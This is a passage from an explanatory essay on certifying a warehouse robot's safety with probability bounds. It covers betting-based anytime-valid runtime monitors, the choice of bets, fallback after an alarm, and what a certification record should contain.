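| Two stalls reclassified as collisions | 3.8% | no |

The failure under Hoeffding's inequality is not a concern, since it comes from a looser calculation on the same assumptions. The last two rows matter more, because either change could be correct. Someone should check whether consecutive moves are related and review the nine stalls before anyone issues a certificate.

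Changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that make the robot fail. The robot passes with a bound of 2.8% if δ is 2.5%, and also if the log is equivalent to only 170 independent moves. With both changes, the bound is 3.2% and the robot fails.

Finally, the builder asks reviewers from outside the project to describe a plausible model that the set excludes. If a reviewer proposes a constant collision rate of 4%, the builder can reply that a robot with that rate would have a 0.3% chance of at most one collision in 200 moves. If another suggests that the robot brakes poorly on a low battery, but every logged move began with a full battery, the log provides no evidence against that model. The builder must then test the robot on a low battery, forbid such moves or add the model to the set. Ammann wants auditing tools that help people find such counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

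Reviewers can go through the operating conditions and ask what would happen if each one changed, as Zou (2026) suggests in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but safety engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates.

### A betting test for the whole set

These checks end when the robot starts work, but its environment may still differ from every model in the set. Ammann lists run-time monitoring among her programme's desired capabilities, describing it as an extra layer of defence that checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment.

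The betting test for a single collision rate extends to a whole set. The gambler again starts with one dollar and, before each move, fixes the factor e(x) by which each possible outcome x would multiply the wealth. The factors must satisfy

Σ p(x)·e(x) ≤ 1 for every distribution p in the set,

so the gambler can't gain on average under any member. The operator rejects the set when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable probability of a false alarm.

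If the set contains the true distribution at every move, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds one dollar, even if the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. With this stopping rule, the expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of ever reaching 1/α, so that probability can't exceed α (Ville's inequality). Because this bound covers the whole run, the operator may check the wealth after every move and stop at any time, as with a confidence sequence.

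*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a test against a group of distributions is also a test against their convex hull, so the builder only has to check the condition at the corners of a credal set. The true distribution may also vary within the set from move to move without making a false alarm more likely.

Take the claim that the robot collides in at most 1.5% of its moves, roughly the IDM's upper bound at s = 2. The gambler might multiply the wealth by 4 after a collision and by about 0.954 after any other move. At a collision rate of exactly 1.5%, the average factor is

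0.015 · 4 + 0.985 · 0.954 ≈ 1,

and at any lower rate it is below 1. After four collisions in 40 moves, the wealth is

4⁴ · 0.954³⁶ ≈ 48.

This is above the threshold of 20 for α = 5%, so the operator rejects the claim.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, prove that any valid monitor can be replaced by one that uses only such bets and raises the alarm no later, provided the set has finitely many corners after each history, as interval MDPs do. This isn't true of all sets. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) reports that bets of this kind can't test whether data come from a log-concave distribution, one of a broad family of single-peaked distributions. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a more general approach, which runs a separate game against each member of the set and counts only the lowest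 wealth.

### Choosing the bets

Ville's inequality limits false alarms whatever fair bets the gambler chooses, but the choice determines how quickly the test detects a false claim. The factors 4 and 0.954 are best for a suspected collision rate of 6%, since 6/1.5 is 4 and 94/98.5 is about 0.954. For a suspected rate of 3%, the best factors are 2 and 0.985. Kurečka and colleagues estimate the detection time by dividing the logarithm of the threshold by the average growth in log wealth per move. For the robot, this gives:

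| True collision rate | Factor of 4 per collision | Factor of 2 per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks |
| 3% | wealth shrinks | about 510 moves |
| 5% | about 120 moves | about 150 moves |
| 10% | about 31 moves | about 54 moves |

With the larger factor, the test will usually miss a robot that collides twice as often as claimed. The gambler can put half a dollar on each strategy and add up the results. This takes about seven more moves than using the better strategy alone when the collision rate is 10%, and about 117 more when it is 3%. Kurečka and colleagues extend this idea to a mixture of 300 strategies.

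A long period of safe operation also delays detection. After one collision in 200 moves, a gambler using the factor of 4 has about 0.0004 dollars left. If the collision rate then jumps to 10%, reaching 20 dollars takes about 113 moves instead of 31. To reduce such losses, Kurečka and colleagues estimate the current distribution and set each outcome's factor to its estimated probability divided by its probability under the member of the set closest to the estimate in relative entropy. When the estimate lies inside the set, it is its own closest member, so every factor is 1 and the gambler risks nothing.

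Testing a large model also requires deciding which observations to pool. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a row of 13 cells. The model gives each intended move a 65% to 85% chance of success, but an unmodelled wind makes the true chance 95% for moves to the right and 55% for moves to the left. When the agent usually tried to go left, a monitor that learned about each transition separately needed about 2,100 steps to detect the error. A monitor that used the agent's coordinates learned that the wind was the same everywhere and needed about 350 steps. An ideal monitor given the true probabilities needed 130.

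*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead scores how well the model predicted each outcome and averages the scores. A betting monitor based on such scores took about 1,200 steps in the same example. But if the agent goes left and right equally often, the errors cancel, so outcomes with a predicted probability of 25% occur 25% of the time overall and the monitor can't detect the wind. The averaged collision rate passed the calibration test for the same reason.

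Kurečka and colleagues compared the monitors in 925 cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with α set to 5%. Whenever the true environment was in the set, every monitor raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. Of the runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm, their mixture missed 5.0%, the score-based monitor 15.8% and the transition-by-transition monitor 21.5%. A builder should therefore include features that might explain a failure, such as floor condition and battery level.

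### When the test rejects the set

After a rejection, the operator stops relying on the certificate and starts a fallback chosen in advance, such as slowing or stopping the robot. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a certificate that assigns each state a danger score. The certificate is valid only if the score never rises on average, so the gambler bets that it will rise. Developers can use the recorded data to revise the certificate or the controller, but only between episodes. In a test on a learned robot controller, the monitor and fallback reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

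Their monitor restarts at one dollar in each episode, so α limits the chance of a false alarm per episode. To keep that limit at 5% across 20 shifts, an operator can divide α by 20, which raises the threshold from 20 to 400 dollars. With the factor of 4, detecting a collision rate of 10% then takes about 62 moves instead of 31. Lowering the threshold at the start of a shift would speed up detection, but Cao and colleagues show that the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds for every possible bet if the threshold is ever below 1/α.

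The engineers then look for the assumption that failed. If all four collisions happened on wet floors, they need separate rates for wet and dry floors. If the collisions began after a software update, the old log records how the robot behaved under different software. Some alarms are false, so the engineers may find no cause, but they still need new evidence before reinstating the certificate.

A set widened until it passes the test may still be wrong. For example, raising the maximum collision rate from 1.5% to 2.3%, and adjusting the bet to match, reduces the wealth after four collisions in 40 moves to about 18 dollars, just below the threshold for an alarm. But the robot collided in 10% of those moves. The absence of an alarm means only that the evidence against a maximum of 2.3% is not yet strong enough to reject it.

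The widened set also has no stated error rate, because the builder chose its width to fit the same data. If the cause was a wet floor, a single higher rate would still be wrong for both wet and dry moves. The old safety proof doesn't cover the added models either. The builder therefore has to correct the failed assumption, rebuild the set by a rule fixed in advance, and have the verifier check the robot again, after which a new monitor can start with one dollar.

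### Harms that the tests can miss

Some harms are too rare to appear during a test. Suppose the set limits fatal accidents to one in a million moves, but the true rate is ten times higher. The robot still has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 moves without a fatal accident. The set includes models in which such accidents never happen, so a fair bet can't gain from an accident-free move. The wealth therefore can't grow until a fatal accident happens.

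Other harms end the record. If the operator scraps each robot after its first collision and starts a new monitor for its replacement, a gambler using the factor of 4 never has more than 4 dollars, so the alarm never sounds, however many robots collide. The operator can solve this by carrying the gambler's wealth over to the next robot. If a collision destroys the recorder before it saves the last entry, the log will omit the collision, and only an independent count of accidents can correct it.

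The environment may also change after a test. Henzinger and colleagues stress that, without assumptions about the environment, past observations can show only how well a model has fitted so far. Even a running monitor reacts late, because with a factor of 4 and a threshold of 20, an alarm requires at least three collisions. For serious harms, the operator should therefore monitor earlier signs, such as near misses and long braking distances, if the model predicts them. Henzinger and colleagues also describe a monitor that gives more weight to transitions that matter for safety.

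### What the record must contain

The operator can also monitor the assumptions directly, but only if someone has written them down. Zou argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether the conditions under which it was validated still hold. If the certificate assumes that at most 10% of moves are on wet floors, the operator can measure that share and withdraw the certificate if it exceeds 10%, before any collision occurs.

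An outsider also needs a reason to believe that the proof concerns this particular robot, a problem that Ammann lists among the programme's open challenges. The record should therefore identify the robot's hardware and software versions as well as the set. For the warehouse robot, it could contain:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Sources | The complete log with dates and sites, all earlier tests including failures, and the experts' questions, answers and seed scores |
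| Assumptions | Independence of moves, the list of outcomes and conditions, and the rate of recording errors, each with its evidence and its effect on the verdict |
| Error rate | δ = 5%, the construction method, the date on which the builder fixed both, and whether δ refers to repeated logs, a posterior or an expert's belief |
| Exclusions | Conditions and outcomes outside the model, and every model that reviewers proposed and the builder rejected, with reasons |
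| Withdrawal | A monitor's wealth of 20 dollars, more than 10% of moves on wet floors, any change to the brakes or software, and the name of the person who must stop the robot |

The builder should publish the data and code along with the record where possible, so that an outsider can rebuild the set and try other assumptions. If the log is confidential, an independent auditor needs access to it, because nobody can tell from a summary of 190 completions, 9 stalls and 1 collision whether the moves came from one shift or twenty.
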